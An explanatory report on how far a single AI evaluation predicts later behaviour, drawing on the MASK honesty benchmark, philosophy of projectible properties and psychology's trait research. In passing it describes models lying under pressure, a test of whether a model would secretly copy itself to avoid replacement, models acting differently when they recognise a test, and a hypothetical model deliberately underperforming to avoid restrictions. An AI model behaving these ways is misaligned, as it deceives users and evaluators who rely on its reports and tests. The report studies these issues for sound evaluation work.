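# Which AI model properties are stable enough for one evaluation to predict later behaviour

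## What does it mean to predict later behaviour from one evaluation?

An evaluation of an AI model is a systematic test of what the model can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations before and after they release a model, and regulators and customers read the results. Most of these readers want to know how the model will behave later, in use, which the test did not cover.

Suppose a company wants a model to answer its customers' email and picks one that has passed a test of honesty under pressure. Six months later, the model has access to the mailbox and the order records and writes several hundred messages a day. A customer asks why a parcel is late, and the records show that the company forgot to send it. How much reason does the test result give to expect the model to answer truthfully?

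One test of this kind is *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,500 cases, each built around a checkable fact. Ren and colleagues ask the model neutral questions and treat the answer it gives consistently as its belief. A separate prompt puts pressure on the model, for instance by giving it facts in private and encouraging it to tell the user something else. If the model then contradicts its belief, the case counts as a lie. Among the models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the cases and Grok 2 in 63%. A language model scored the responses and agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150 checked cases, so these rates contain some error.

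### The model and the software around it

The model in the example is a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce, translate or summarise text. Its input, the prompt, can include a user's question, a developer's standing instructions and any accompanying documents. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of sampling, the same prompt can produce an honest reply on Monday and a dishonest one on Tuesday, even if nothing has changed.

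Developers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines fine-tuning as further training on additional data, which adapts a model to one task or makes it more useful in general.

On its own, a model only produces text. To answer email, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), which is software that gives it tools and memory, carries out the commands it writes, and calls it again in a loop. The model and harness together make an agent. The same model can be used in many harnesses, and a test result strictly applies to only one combination. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) illustrates this with a cap on the number of tokens an agent may use. A low cap distorts the score if testers want to measure the model's ability, but the score is sound if they want to measure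 that model with that harness and token budget. It is then uncertain whether the score applies to any other setup.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do when several actions are open to it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, analyse a capability as reliable success if the model "tried". For a language model, trying can mean just that the prompt and the harness direct its output at the task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, illustrate the difference between capability and propensity with a model that knows how to instruct someone in building a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. Both are dispositions, which are properties defined by what a thing would do under given conditions. The email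 company can assume that the model is able to write a true sentence about a parcel, so its question is about a propensity.

The two also need different measurements. Test theory gives a model's capability a value θ and places the difficulty b of each task on the same scale. The chance of success is then

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When θ equals b the chance is one half, and the number a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get harder. More capability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can do as much damage as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. On average these options pay $10, $15 and $5. A timid agent takes the first, a reckless one takes the last, and both lose money. So each task gets a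 lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and the chance of success is proportional to

σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)),

a hill-shaped curve that is high only between the limits.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families up and down such scales, estimated each model's position from one benchmark, and successfully predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. This is encouraging, but because the prompts induced the propensities, it shows that a position can carry over to new tasks while the instruction stays in force. It leaves open whether a model without such an instruction keeps a steady position. The scales are also still rough. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended them to 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, with levels from −3 to +3. One language model wrote each test item to fit two intended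 limits, and another rated the items without seeing those limits. The rater matched both limits exactly on 30.5% of the items and came within one level on both for 83.2%.

### What can differ between the test and the mailbox

"Context" here means everything that can differ between the evaluation and the later case, which is a lot for the email agent.

| What changes | In the honesty test | In the mailbox six months later |
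|---|---|---|
| Items | A fixed set of cases | Questions that no test author thought of |
| Wording | Complete, edited prompts | Typing errors, forwarded threads, other languages |
| Situation | Pressure to misstate one fact | A late parcel, an angry customer, a sales target |
| Tools | None | Sending mail, searching records, issuing refunds |
| Length | Usually a single reply | Threads that run for weeks, with stored notes |
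| Model | The version under test | An updated or fine-tuned version |
| Users | Contributors who wrote the prompts | Customers who learn which complaints get results |

It would be convenient if these differences acted like random noise, because noise shrinks as testers add cases. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that they do not. They write the score on item i as

φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε_i,

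where θ_i is the model's underlying ability on that item, s the effect of phrasing, r the effect of settings such as those for sampling, and g the effect of surroundings such as a system prompt. Only ε_i is noise. The other terms push the score in a definite direction for as long as the conditions stay the same, so ten thousand repetitions with one phrasing yield a very precise measurement of that phrasing.

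Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare two inputs that show how much an evaluation can differ from the situation it is meant to predict. In the first, a questionnaire, the model is told that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. In the second, set in a workplace, the model reads about the update in a cheerful email, in between lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Nobody mentions copying or asks the model what it would do. To predict behaviour in the second case from the answer in the first, an evaluator has to assume that answers carry over to the same model inside a harness, and that behaviour carries over from one real situation to another, including from situations the model recognises as tests to those it does not. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young are especially doubtful of the first assumption, but they acknowledge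 that their evidence is preliminary and the question open.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that adding a harness made some models less sycophantic and others more so, where sycophancy is the tendency to flatter or agree with users. A company therefore could not predict agent scores by applying the same correction to every model's chat score.

What users will type is even harder to predict, because it depends on their own choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface and the workflow. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) concludes that past conversations alone cannot identify the process behind future ones. Even a test made from the company's own email archive would therefore depend on an assumption about next year's customers.

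### Four predictions that need different evidence

"Will the agent be honest?" can mean at least four questions, and a test may provide good evidence about one of them and almost none about another.

A company choosing between two models needs to know which will do better, so only their ranking in the test has to hold in later use. Both models may lie far more in the mailbox than in the test, and the choice will still be right if the model that lied less in the test also lies less in the mailbox.

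Predicting how often the agent will lie requires more evidence, because the rate must also carry over from the test to later use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements: enough cases to separate a real difference from sampling noise, test inputs that represent the inputs in use, and evidence that a pass reflects something beyond the particular cases in the test. The second requirement applies to the mix of cases as well. If half the test cases are hard but only one in fifty messages in the mailbox is, the test will give the wrong rate for that mailbox, even if every case is realistic.

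Whether a behaviour will ever occur depends on how many messages the agent sends. Suppose it lies in one message in 1,000. A test of 1,000 similar messages has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of finding no lies. But at 500 messages a day, the company should expect one lie every two days on average. If a test of 1,000 independent messages finds no lies, it rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 0.3%, and only for messages like those in the test.

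Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times to compare how often a model lies with whether it ever lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases on a single run and in 42.1% at least once in ten runs. If every case had the same 26.6% chance of a lie on each run, the second figure would have been near 95%. The model must have lied repeatedly on some prompts, while on well over half it didn't lie in any of the ten runs, so few prompts had a rate close to the average.

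Finally, someone may ask whether a model is capable of a behaviour at all. A single instance proves that it is, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it isn't. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability from showing it, and testers can observe only what the model shows. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in machine-learning engineering with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, in which the share of its solutions that beat the median human competitor rose from 13.6% with one harness to 59.1% with a better one. To argue that a model cannot do something, testers have to try seriously to make it do so, with good tools, fine-tuning and hostile prompts, and their conclusion is only as strong as that attempt.

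### Correlation across models and consistency within one

Much of the evidence on whether one test predicts another comes from giving several tests to many models and checking whether the scores correlate. In an invented example of such a study, five models take four honesty tests, each scored by the percentage of cases in which the model lies.

| Model | Short question | Press statement | Sales chat | Email agent |
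|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 30 | 55 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 35 | 62 |
| C | 5 | 18 | 33 | 64 |
| D | 6 | 22 | 42 | 70 |
| E | 9 | 28 | 50 | 79 |
| Average | 5 | 18 | 38 | 66 |

A correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the short question, the five models' distances from the average are −3, −2, 0, 1 and 4. For the email agent, they are −11, −4, −2, 4 and 13. Multiplying each model's two distances together and adding the products gives 97. The largest possible sum, given the spread of the two columns, is √(30 × 326), or about 98.9, where 30 and 326 are the sums of the squared distances in each column. The correlation is 97/98.9, or 0.98.

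Rank correlation applies the same calculation to the models' positions instead of their scores. It is 1 between the short question and the email agent, because the models are in the same order on both, but only 0.7 between the press statement and the sales chat, where A, B and C change places. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 across six real benchmarks for agents.

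The first principal component condenses all four columns into one number per model. The analyst standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then finds the weighted sum that spreads the models as far apart as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here all four weights are close to 0.5, and the component accounts for about 96% of the variation. This could be read as evidence that honesty is one stable property, of which A has the most and E the least.

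The rates differ much more along each row. Model C lies in 5% of short questions and 64% of emails. Every model's rate rises by more than 50 points from the first column to the last, while the widest gap between two models on any one test is 24 points. The correlation and the principal component don't reflect this rise, because both calculations first subtract the column averages, which go from 5% to 66%. A company that used the short questions to choose A over E would choose well, but if it expected C to lie in only 5% of emails, it would be wrong by a factor of nearly thirteen.

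Correlations can also be close to zero when each model's behaviour barely changes between tests. This could happen if all five models lied in 9% to 11% of cases on every test, with their ranking varying randomly from test to test.

Correlations also depend on which models are in the table, and a sixth model trained in a new way might not follow the pattern of the other five. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make a related distinction between methods that derive a property from a population of models and methods that rate what each task demands. The second kind can place a model on the scale using only that model's results. For the email company, the most direct evidence would be a row of the table showing how often the chosen model lies in each of several situations, inside the harness the company plans to use.

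## What makes a property safe to generalise from?

Even a row like that covers only the situations the company has tested. To predict tomorrow's email, the company has to describe what the tested replies had in common, for instance "the model is honest", and assume that the next reply will fit that description. Philosophers call a property projectible if its observed cases give good reason to expect the same in unobserved cases. Many descriptions fit any set of observations, but only some are projectible.

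### Green, grue and honest

The standard example comes from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose that every emerald examined before some time t is green. Call a thing "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t is then both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first emerald examined after t will be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. Examining more emeralds before t wouldn't help, because each would again be both green and grue.

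*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies the riddle to AI. Suppose a model scores highly on legal questions that come with all the necessary texts. The score fits the description "good at legal reasoning", but also "good at answering questions about supplied texts" and "good at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". All three descriptions fit the model's results on the test, but they lead to different predictions about how it will do when it must find the current law, compare sources and write a memo with citations. More questions of the same type would not show which description is right.

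The email company has the same problem. Its test results may fit "honest", "honest in single replies", "honest unless the operator has set a sales target" and "honest when the prompt looks like a test". The last description has the same structure as "grue", with "looks like a test" replacing "examined before t". People dismiss grue because they see no reason why the date of an examination should affect a stone's colour. An evaluator can't dismiss the last description just because it sounds contrived, since developers may have trained the model on material that resembles tests, which could make it behave differently in them. The company needs cases where the descriptions predict different behaviour, such as emails written under a sales target.

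### Why some categories support prediction

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have often used "green" in predictions that came true and have never used "grue", so they should go on projecting "green". "Honest" also has a long history, but as a description of people. To be entrenched for language models, the word would need a record of models that testers called honest and that then behaved honestly in use. One objection is that even a good new scientific term has no such record. Entrenchment also doesn't explain why the earlier predictions succeeded, which an evaluator needs to know when conditions change.

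Richard Boyd offered a causal explanation. On his account, many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters, sets of properties that often occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members of a species, for example, resemble each other partly because they interbreed and face the same selection pressures. A member can lack a few of the typical properties and still belong to the species. *Natural Kindness* (Slater, 2014) sets out and criticises Boyd's account.

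By this standard, "good at mathematics" is safe to generalise from only if something in the model or its training makes skill at arithmetic, algebra and finding errors in proofs occur together. Benchmark scores that rise together could reflect such a mechanism or only how developers happen to train models. "Honest" would similarly need a mechanism that connects truthful answers under pressure with admitting mistakes and reporting accurately on finished work. A model could learn each of these behaviours separately and show all of them in a test, but the company would still have little reason to expect it to be honest in other ways.

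Slater objects that a mechanism doesn't guarantee stability. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature only while it has power, so it fully explains the steady temperature only if something also keeps the power on. Similarly, training might give a model a process that keeps its answers truthful in short conversations but stops working in long agent tasks.

Slater also argues that a mechanism is unnecessary. Prediction needs the cluster to be stable, whatever the reason. He compares the properties to a clique of friends: if Peg, Quinn and Ralph are at the mall, Sarah and Tim are probably there too. If [φ] is the whole cluster and [φ₁], [φ₂] and so on are parts of it, then for anything x,

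([φ₁]x ⇒ [φ]x) ∧ ([φ₂]x ⇒ [φ]x) ∧ …

The arrow means that having the part makes it probable that x has the whole cluster, and ∧ means "and". These connections must also be robust, meaning they would still hold if circumstances were different. For "honest", various combinations of honest behaviours would each have to make the rest probable.

Properties that reliably occur together don't necessarily last. An agent could be honest in every respect on Monday and in none by Friday. A company relying on one evaluation needs the properties both to occur together and to last.

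*Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds* (Valero, 2023) recounts Manolo Martínez's objection to Slater. Suppose Peg, Quinn and Ralph are in a tense love triangle. Seeing one of them at the mall doesn't help predict where the others are, but seeing two is good evidence that the third is absent. Martínez argues that some scientific categories, including some in genetics, support prediction only through such combinations. Similarly, an agent's obedience to its operator and its skill at persuasion might together be a good predictor of whether it will lie to customers, even if each is a poor predictor alone.

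Muhammad Ali Khalidi, in *Natural Categories and Human Kinds* (2013), treats kinds as nodes in causal networks. A few core properties cause many others, and no mechanism has to keep them in balance. Honesty would then need a core, perhaps a tendency to state whatever the model internally represents as true. Researchers could test this by strengthening or weakening the supposed core and checking whether other honest behaviours change with it. But researchers can divide causes at many levels of detail. Carl Craver, whom Slater discusses, argued that human perspectives partly decide where one mechanism ends and the next begins. One researcher may find a single cause of honesty where another finds separate causes for admitting errors and for resisting pressure, so they would generalise differently from the same test.

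Valero avoids these disputes by equating a kind's naturalness with its projectibility. Projectibility comes in degrees, and nearly every category has some. Even "things heavier than my head" supports a few predictions. "Honest" will therefore support some predictions about a model, and the company has to find out which ones and how reliable they are. Slater's condition is the easiest to check because it requires only observations of behaviour. But without knowing what causes the stability, the company would have little warning of when it might end.

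### Masks and finks

Capabilities and propensities are dispositions, and circumstances can mask a disposition without removing it. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, because it would break if someone did. If someone wraps the glass in thick bubble wrap before striking it, it won't break, but it is still fragile.

Harding and Sharadin compare the wrapping to a content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model and filter together cannot produce such outputs, though the model itself still can. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) discuss a glass in a protective box, and recommend deciding first whether to measure the glass alone or the glass and box together. The email company mainly cares about the complete system. But the filter could fail, just as a strong enough shake can break a glass in its box, so the company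 also has reason to find out what the model would do without it.

A fink changes an object's disposition itself when someone tests for it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device on a dead electrical wire that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Anyone who tests the wire this way will find it live, although it is dead at all other times.

An ordinary test doesn't change a model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. So when a model answers truthfully because it recognises a test, it is simpler to say that it has one unchanged disposition to lie in some conditions and tell the truth in others. Signs of a test are among the conditions in which it tells the truth. Finks, which change a disposition when it is tested, are more likely when the test leaves a trace. For example, an agent with memory might store a note that someone has been checking its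 replies.

Fine-tuning a model to bring out a hidden capability also changes what testers are measuring. Harding and Sharadin regard the fine-tuned model as a new model. They add that if very little training brings out the capability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

### Capability as success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin's analysis lets us distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that isn't trying. To count a model as able to do a task, they require some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and sampling settings, in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model counts as trying when its output is best explained as directed at the task.

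They propose a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when testers change something relevant to the task, and stay the same when they change something irrelevant. Suppose a model gives 57 as the answer to 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when testers replace 23 with 24, but not when they ask for "the sum of" the original numbers. If the prompt also told it to output 57 whatever the question, it would give 57 for 24 + 34 as well, so its first answer would not be evidence that it can add. Testers discard outputs that fail this test and count successes among the rest. They repeat this under other conditions and credit the model with the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions.

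This is also a practical way to deal with Goodman's riddle, because testers look for inputs on which rival descriptions disagree. Harding and Sharadin cite an experiment on BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Simple shortcuts, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words, explained much of its success. Its performance fell when researchers chose examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

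The definition also helps explain the effect of safety training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model towards responses that people prefer. The trained model produces hate speech in far fewer situations, but suitable prompts or a little fine-tuning can bring it back. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the training mostly reduces how often the model tries to produce hate speech and leaves its success when it does try unchanged. In this report's terms, that is a change in propensity rather than capability.

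But suppose that training worked so well that no prompt could ever make the model try. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that it has lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and suggest also requiring that the model have some practically available action by which it would succeed. For a language model, an action is more available when the outputs that would carry it out are more probable. This requirement gives a sensible answer for the perfectly trained model, but it makes capability depend partly on what the model is likely to do, which is close to a propensity.

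### Task demands and incentives

Voudouris and colleagues separate capability from propensity by asking which features of the context change the behaviour. They write both as

p(v | π, θ).

- **v** is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer or a lie.
- **π** stands for the features of the context that affect the behaviour. (It has nothing to do with the number 3.14.)
- **θ** stands for the properties of the system that combine with the context to produce the behaviour. Testers cannot observe θ directly.
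- **p** is the probability of v, and the vertical bar means "given".

To measure a disposition, testers keep the system fixed, vary π and record how the probability changes. For a capability, they vary the demands of the task, which in arithmetic might be the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. The result is a curve, or a surface if several demands vary, that can show, for instance, the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds. For a propensity, they vary incentives, such as how urgent a request seems or whether anyone appears to be watching.

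An average benchmark score loses this information. Voudouris and colleagues compare it to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five of them react, the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5%. Hotter tea tends to score higher, but the score depends on which indicators are used and can't be used to estimate temperatures outside their range.

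They make a similar criticism of the success curve σ(a(θ − b)) when researchers estimate the difficulty b only from which models fail an item. "Difficult" then just means that many of the tested models failed the item. Before running the model, testers should instead measure features of the item, such as the number of steps it requires.

The same approach could help with tasks that are too dangerous to test. Engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it, and evaluators could measure a model on harmless tasks with the same demands as a dangerous one. But Goodman's riddle applies here too, because many curves fit the tested points and then diverge. Choosing between them requires a theory of which features matter, and Voudouris and colleagues say that AI evaluation does not yet have a mature one.

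They introduce honesty as a propensity to give honest answers under pressure, but then define the behaviour as giving disallowed advice, so a model could refuse all such advice and still lie about a parcel. Demands and incentives can also change together. For example, a long email thread makes it harder for the agent to keep track of the facts and gives an angry customer more opportunities to press it, so testers would have to vary length and pressure separately.

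### A model that fails because it did not try

Suppose a model can solve most problems in a mathematics test but gets only 20% right because the prompt suggests that a high score will lead to restrictions on its use. "Bad at mathematics" is a better entrenched description than "bad at mathematics when a high score would lead to restrictions", so an evaluator who relied on entrenchment would wrongly expect the model to fail in use as well.

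For Boyd and Khalidi, the low score matters less than whether the causes of mathematical success are still in place, and the model's behaviour in this one test can't settle that. Slater's clusters offer an indirect clue. The low score looks out of place if the model still explains proofs and corrects other people's errors, but not if it underperforms at everything mathematical.

Voudouris and colleagues would have testers keep the same problems and remove the threat of restrictions. If the score then rose, they would attribute the earlier failures to a propensity. Harding and Sharadin would discard the answers that were not directed at solving the problems. Their behavioural test would usually catch refusals and random answers, but it can miss systematic errors. For example, a model that adds one to every correct sum would answer 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, and would repeat 58 when testers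 reworded the first question. It would pass the test for trying, so its wrong answers would count as failed attempts.

Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't always show which explanation is best, and they suggest examining the model's internal states as well. Their definition would still count this model as able to add if testers found conditions in which it answered correctly. Testers can therefore predict much more safely from a failure if they have varied the incentives and the model has kept failing.

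### Two sound results may not connect

The email company will rarely have one study that covers everything from the model to the customer. It may have a developer's honesty test, a study of the harness and figures on how many errors its staff catch. Reynolds argues that each of these can be sound while the conclusion drawn from them together is not:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

Here C₁ and C₂ are inferences, Warr means the evidence is good enough for the intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making the first inference and then the second. The crossed arrow means "does not imply".

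To check a chain of studies, Reynolds describes the end of one study and the start of the next in five respects: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Suppose a model in one study answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the texts. In another study, lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable, because neither study measured omissions. If the product leaves out a decisive case in 20% of its drafts, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos are still defective.

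Something similar has happened with real legal research products, which companies advertised as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) because they retrieved documents from trusted databases. According to an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues (2025), which Reynolds cites, tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

A chain can also fail when all five descriptions match. Suppose a system with a high benchmark score produces defects in 10 of 100 drafts, a system with a low score produces them in 40 of 100, and reviewers catch 90% of all these defects. If that rate applied to each system, 1 and 4 defects would remain. But if the high-scoring system's defects are omissions, half of which the reviewers miss, and the other system's are invented citations, all of which they catch, then 5 and 0 remain. The reviewers still catch 45 of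 50 defects, or 90%, but the system with better drafts has worse final memos. If B is the benchmark score, D a defect in the draft and Z a defect after review, the prediction requires P(Z | D, B), but the review study provides only P(Z | D).

Reynolds works through a longer case with invented results. An employment-law group in Ontario is considering a product that searches a legal database and drafts memos. The product is built on a model with a high legal-reasoning score, and a lawyer reviews every memo. The group plans to use it to answer whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed employee should receive. It samples 200 past requests of each type and runs each one twice, once with an ordinary search and once with similar but irrelevant cases added to the search results.

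The group sets its rule in advance. A use passes if the data show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos are defective and no untraceable citations remain. It fails if the defect rate is clearly above 3% or any untraceable citation remains. Otherwise, the result is unresolved.

| Request and search | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound on final defect rate | Result |
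|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Passes |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Fails |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Fails |

The group can't generalise from one question to the other, even though both belong to employment law and the product is the same in every row. The group also has no evidence about a later version of the model or database.

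These results also don't confirm that the benchmark predicts performance. The model had the same benchmark score for all 400 requests, so the score can't explain why some memos were defective and others weren't. To test the benchmark, the group would need to run several systems on the same requests. It doesn't need to do this for its own decision, because it can rely on the local study instead of inferring performance from the benchmark.

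For longer chains, Reynolds proposes an audit of each join. Evaluators compare the five descriptions, check that the two studies' assumptions are compatible, carry over the uncertainty and name an observation that would overturn the conclusion. Generalizability theory covers part of this work within a single study by estimating how well a score generalises across the conditions that the study varies. The audit still depends on someone thinking of the differences that matter, and an evaluator can narrow a failing claim until it passes. Reynolds also recommends testing whether the audit improves decisions.

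### Classifications that change what they classify

This section has so far assumed that describing a property doesn't change it. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), discussed cases where it does. Classifying a particle as a quark doesn't affect the particle, but people can change their behaviour when they learn how doctors or teachers classify them, and institutions may treat them differently because of the classification. The old description may then no longer fit, and experts revise it. Hacking called such categories interactive kinds. One of his main examples was multiple personality, where the diagnosis and the behaviour of patients changed together.

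A single version of a model is more like the quark in this respect, because publishing its honesty score doesn't change its parameters. But test results can affect later versions, because developers use them to decide what to train next. Descriptions of the tests, and of how earlier models failed them, can also end up in later models' training data. Those models might then imitate the failures described or produce the answers that pass. Researchers could measure the effect of this text by training otherwise identical models with and without it.

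Hacking's human examples usually involve people who are aware of how others classify them, and it is unclear whether anything comparable holds for models. But a classification can also change the things it classifies through the actions of the people who use it. Dog breeders classify dogs by temperament and breed from the ones they prefer, which changes later dogs even though no dog knows about the classification. In this broader sense, successive versions of a model form an interactive kind, even if the text about evaluations has no effect.

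Training a model on the behaviours in a test can make the test a weaker indicator of the property it is meant to measure. For example, if developers train a new version on the behaviours in an honesty test, its score may improve while it admits mistakes no more often than before. The email company would then have to use messages that played no part in the training to check whether a good score still goes with honest behaviour elsewhere.

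## What did psychology learn about stable traits and changing situations?

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal with no apparent risk of being caught. Children could change answers while marking their own tests, exaggerate their results in an athletic contest or keep coins that came with a puzzle. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) reported an average correlation of about 0.23 between children's behaviour on different tests. Most children cheated in some situations and not in others. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mainly a collection of habits, each tied to particular situations.

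They had been looking for cross-situational consistency, which is how closely people keep the same rank on a behaviour from one situation to another. Like the correlations between models, it is unaffected by the overall level of cheating.

Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes a similarly disappointing result. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of extraversion in 51 boys at a summer camp. He used daily records of their behaviour, such as how much of the time each boy talked at table, to compare 21 situations. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14.

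Walter Mischel reviewed four decades of such results in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and found that correlations rarely rose above about 0.3. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, puts the ceiling at 0.3 to 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that the more honest of two children in one situation will also be the more honest in another about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is less consistency than people usually expect when they call a child honest.

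Many psychologists read the book as an attack on the whole idea of personality, and for more than a decade they argued over whether persons or situations explain more of behaviour. Mischel later called this debate futile, and he thought researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong place.

### What averaging can and cannot do

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, just as a single question is a poor test of what a student knows. He had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks, then compared their averages over odd-numbered days with their averages over even-numbered days. Scores from any two single days correlated weakly, but averages over about two weeks often correlated at 0.8 or more. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) sampled 42 people at 3,512 randomly chosen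 moments and also found that their average levels tended to be consistent, although single responses were rarely very consistent.

Psychologists had known since 1910 why averaging helps. In that year Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published the formula, Brown in *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities*. Suppose the scores in each situation have a variance of 1 and every pair of situations correlates at r. Add up each person's scores in k situations. The variance of this total is k + k(k − 1)r, where k comes from the situations themselves and the rest from the pairs among them. The covariance of this total with a total from k other situations is k²r, because each situation in one set pairs with each situation in the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the two totals, which psychologists call the reliability of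 the composite:

k²r / (k + k(k − 1)r) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.3 and ten situations, this is 3/3.7, or 0.81.

Predicting one new situation is much harder. The covariance of the total with a single new score is only kr, so the correlation is

kr / √(k + k(k − 1)r),

which approaches √r as k grows. For r = 0.3, the limit is 0.55.

| Situations in the average | Correlation with a new average of the same length | Correlation with one new situation |
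|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Averaging behaviour over a hundred situations instead of ten makes the average much more reliable but raises its correlation with behaviour in a new situation by only 0.05. Even with an unlimited number of situations, the individual with the higher average honesty would be the more honest of two in a new situation only about 68% of the time.

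The same data can therefore support both Mischel and Epstein. With Newcomb's average correlation of 0.14, the boys' averages over two sets of 21 situations would correlate at 0.77, so the boys may well have differed reliably in how sociable they were overall. But an average over any number of situations could correlate at most 0.37 with their behaviour in one new situation. If the same numbers held for AI models, the email company could use a broad set of honesty tests to choose the model that lies less across all its messages, but it would know much less about which model lies less in a particular situation, such as when a parcel is late.

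The formula assumes that all pairs of situations correlate equally. Suppose that honesty tests in chat correlate at 0.6 with each other but only at 0.1 with tests of email agents. An average of ten chat tests would correlate at 0.94 with an average of ten other chat tests, at 0.75 with a single new chat test, and at 0.125 with a single agent test. The high reliability gives no information about the correlation with the agent test, because both averages come from chat.

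Mischel and Philip Peake made a similar objection to Epstein in 1982. One day in a person's life often resembles the next, so agreement between odd and even days may only show that people behave consistently when the same situations recur. They had observed 63 college students in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library, looking at behaviour that other students at the college considered signs of conscientiousness. The students behaved fairly consistently each time they were in the same type of situation, but their behaviour varied a great deal from one type of situation to another.

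### If this situation, then that behaviour

If people behave consistently within each type of situation but differently between types, the differences may be predictable. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright tested this at a residential summer camp for children with behaviour problems, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks (Mischel and Shoda, 1995, *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*).

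Earlier researchers had usually defined situations by place or activity, such as woodwork or the playground. For the camp study, the researchers first asked children and staff to describe other campers and looked at how they qualified their descriptions, for instance with "when someone teases him about his glasses". The features that stood out were whether an encounter was pleasant and whether the other person was an adult or a child. The observers then recorded behaviour in five situations: a peer teased or provoked the child, an adult warned the child, an adult excluded the child from an activity for a while, a peer made a friendly approach, or an adult praised the child.

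For each situation, the researchers measured how many standard deviations a child was above or below the camp average. This adjusts for the fact that most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, and leaves each child's own profile. Child 9 was much more verbally aggressive than the others after an adult's warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer approached in a friendly way. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the camp average, when a peer approached in a friendly way, and not especially aggressive after a warning.

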